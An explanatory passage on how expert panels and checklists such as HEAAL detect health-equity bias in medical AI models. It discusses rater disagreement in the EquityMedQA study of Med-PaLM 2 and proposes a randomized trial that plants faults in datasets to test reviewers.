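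HEAAL, a framework for hospitals from the Health AI Partnership, has 37 procedures for an existing AI tool and 34 for a new one. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of testing at Duke Health on its own model for detecting sepsis in children. The first round showed that staff had to repeat similar analyses, so the designers reordered the steps. After the second round, the project manager found the framework demanding but manageable.

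These tests measured whether people could use HEAAL, not whether it finds bias. All the models used to design it came from the hospitals themselves, whereas most hospitals buy their AI tools. The partnership's earlier interviews, which included 13 experts on AI ethics and bias, also produced no agreement on the best way to assess a product's effect on health inequities.

### Physicians, equity experts and the public

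The best evidence on how reviewers differ comes from *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), a study of Google's medical language model Med-PaLM 2. The study introduced EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Raters judged the model's answers with a form that listed six kinds of bias, including stereotypes and failure to mention structural causes of inequity.

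Physicians, health equity experts and members of the US public all rated the answers to one set of 238 questions, which mixed ordinary medical questions with provocative ones.

| | Physicians | Health equity experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the study | 11 | 9 | 262 |
| Answers that a majority rated as biased | 4 | 19 | 50 |
| Individual ratings that reported bias | 8% | 22% | 43% |
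| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All three groups scored close to 0. Physicians scored much higher on Randolph's kappa, at 0.74, because it gives more credit for agreeing that an answer is fine. That score implies that two physicians gave the same verdict about 87% of the time, but since they reported bias in only 8% of ratings, they would have matched about 85% of the time by chance.

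Physicians and equity experts don't always differ in how often they report bias. Across the seven EquityMedQA datasets, physicians reported bias in 14% of answers and equity experts in 13%. Five of the nine equity experts also had medical training.

Among members of the public, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings, compared with 22% for people aged 65 or over. Black participants reported it more often than White participants (59% vs. 37%), and a significant difference remained after adjustment for age and gender. A panel with one lay member could therefore get very different advice depending on whom it invites.

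More reports of bias don't necessarily mean better detection, because there was no correct answer to check each item against. The public may have noticed harms that professionals overlooked, or mistaken poor medical answers for biased ones.

A few answers contained errors that medicine has already recognized. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended the old race-based kidney calculators. These raters had a list of biases in front of them, but they typically spent only about a minute on each item, and the list evidently didn't make up for their haste.

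Pfohl and colleagues also found much more bias than an earlier study of the same model, in which raters answered a single question about demographic bias. This suggests that a detailed list leads raters to report more bias. However, the earlier raters judged bias as one of 12 aspects of quality, so they may have paid less attention to it.

A panel that votes on concerns can miss problems that few members notice. Suppose nine members each have a 20% chance of noticing a problem, as with the skin myth, and work independently. The chance that at least one notices is 87%, but the chance that a majority does is only 2%. Panels should therefore collect written concerns before any discussion and keep those that only one person raised. This also produces more false alarms. If each member wrongly suspects 5% of sound findings, at least one of the nine will object to 37% of them.

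The results also support using a mixed panel, but they don't show which mix is best. Rating a written answer is different from explaining why an X-ray model responds to bones. Knowledge of the clinic that supplied the data may matter more for explaining the model than a general readiness to see bias.

### Objections to the method

A determined panel can find a social explanation for almost any result. If the readmission models had missed more Black patients, this would have looked like bias against them. The models instead missed more White patients, and the researchers suggested that White patients overuse hospitals while Black patients underuse them. Earlier research supports this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it in their own data. Biological explanations are just as easy to invent, though, and testing a prediction made in advance can rule out either kind.

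Reviewers can also fill in a checklist without thinking. Kim and colleagues worry that hospitals will use HEAAL as a "rubber stamp," for example by choosing a favorable group of patients for the analysis. They propose a public registry, similar to those for clinical trials, where hospitals would register an assessment and then report their progress. The determinants checklist has no pass mark to manipulate, but a panel could still write "considered" beside all 27 items. It helps to require a named rule or practice, a predicted direction and a test for every item the panel calls relevant. A mention alone isn't enough, since 29 of the 35 Dutch studies at least touched on bias in their data and only one described a way to reduce it.

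Panels are expensive, and the developer often chooses their members. The BE-FAIR team met for two years. HEAAL's designers accept that hospitals can't apply all of HEAAL to every tool without significant support. They also want each new site to repeat the assessment because patients and workflows differ. They suggest that insurers could pay more for AI products that have passed a rigorous review. It is cheaper to start with a short review of the label and the missing data, and convene a full panel only for models that affect many patients or serious decisions. Gupta and colleagues report that a part-time statistical analyst is enough to compare groups.

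Independence is harder to achieve. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes a group of outside experts in fields such as law, education and social justice. Google researchers set up the group, which has advised the company's product teams since 2019. The members are paid and meet monthly, and they helped design the rating forms for EquityMedQA, so outsiders can influence a developer's methods. But the group has no veto and no formal role in the company's AI governance, and the favorable account of its work comes from its organizers and members. A hospital that buys a model can reduce the conflict of interest by choosing its own reviewers and publishing any dissent.

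A checklist written for the United States may not work well in other countries. The Netherlands has universal healthcare, yet ethnic minorities there have more chronic disease and face barriers to mental healthcare. A Dutch panel would probably spend less time on insurance coverage and more on language and migration background. It would also need to check how the data define groups, since the national statistics office replaced its "Western/non-Western" classification in 2022. In India, a panel would need to ask about caste, which no checklist item mentions. Panels in most countries can probably keep the four levels, but local experts should rewrite the items before the review begins.

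Finally, the list doesn't rank its items by importance. Applying all 27 to the 15 findings that the Google panel discussed in detail would mean discussing 405 combinations, which would take almost seven hours at one minute each. Fixed weights wouldn't solve this, because transport matters a great deal for a model that predicts missed appointments but little for one used only in intensive care. A panel can set its own order by asking how many patients a problem would affect, how badly it could harm them, and how quickly someone could check it. Quick checks, such as counting X-ray views, should usually come first.

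### A trial of the checklist

Researchers could test whether the checklist adds anything by running a randomized trial with problems they planted themselves. Famous cases such as the cost algorithm wouldn't work because many reviewers would recognize them.

1. A separate team takes real medical datasets and introduces one fault into each. It might delete diagnoses for patients who live far from a clinic, switch a laboratory equation at half the hospitals, or send the sickest older patients elsewhere. This team shouldn't see the checklist, or it may plant only problems that the list covers.
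2. The team trains a model on each dataset. It also prepares sound models, including some that rely on a real biological difference between groups, to catch reviewers who blame society for everything.
3. The researchers recruit panels with the same mix of expertise and randomly assign half of them to use the checklist. The others get the same documents and the same amount of time, with only an instruction to look for possible bias. Panels can't switch halfway, because nobody can forget the list after reading it.
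4. Every member writes down suspicions alone before the discussion. Each panel then submits a ranked list, with a mechanism, a predicted direction and a proposed test for each suspicion.
5. Judges who don't know which panels had the checklist compare the answers with the planted faults.

The main result would be the share of faults for which a panel identified the right mechanism. The researchers should also report false suspicions per model, hours spent, and how often panel members independently named the same fault. A third group using a general data-quality checklist would help show how much of any benefit comes from these 27 items rather than from having any checklist.

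Such a trial would need about 240 reviewers if unaided panels find 40% of the faults and the checklist raises this to 60%. This assumes 24 panels of five people in each group, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting the difference if each panel reviews six faulty models and its results are slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.1). Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 100 panels in each group. A pilot with 48 people working alone would cost much less and could test for the larger effect, but not for the effect of panel discussion.

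Planted faults are probably more clear-cut than real ones, so a second stage should use models already in use in hospitals. Analysts would test every suspicion from both kinds of panel without knowing which panel raised it, preferably against outcomes other than the one the model was trained to predict. If the checklist panels produced more confirmed problems per hour, hospitals would have a good reason to pay for the longer list.
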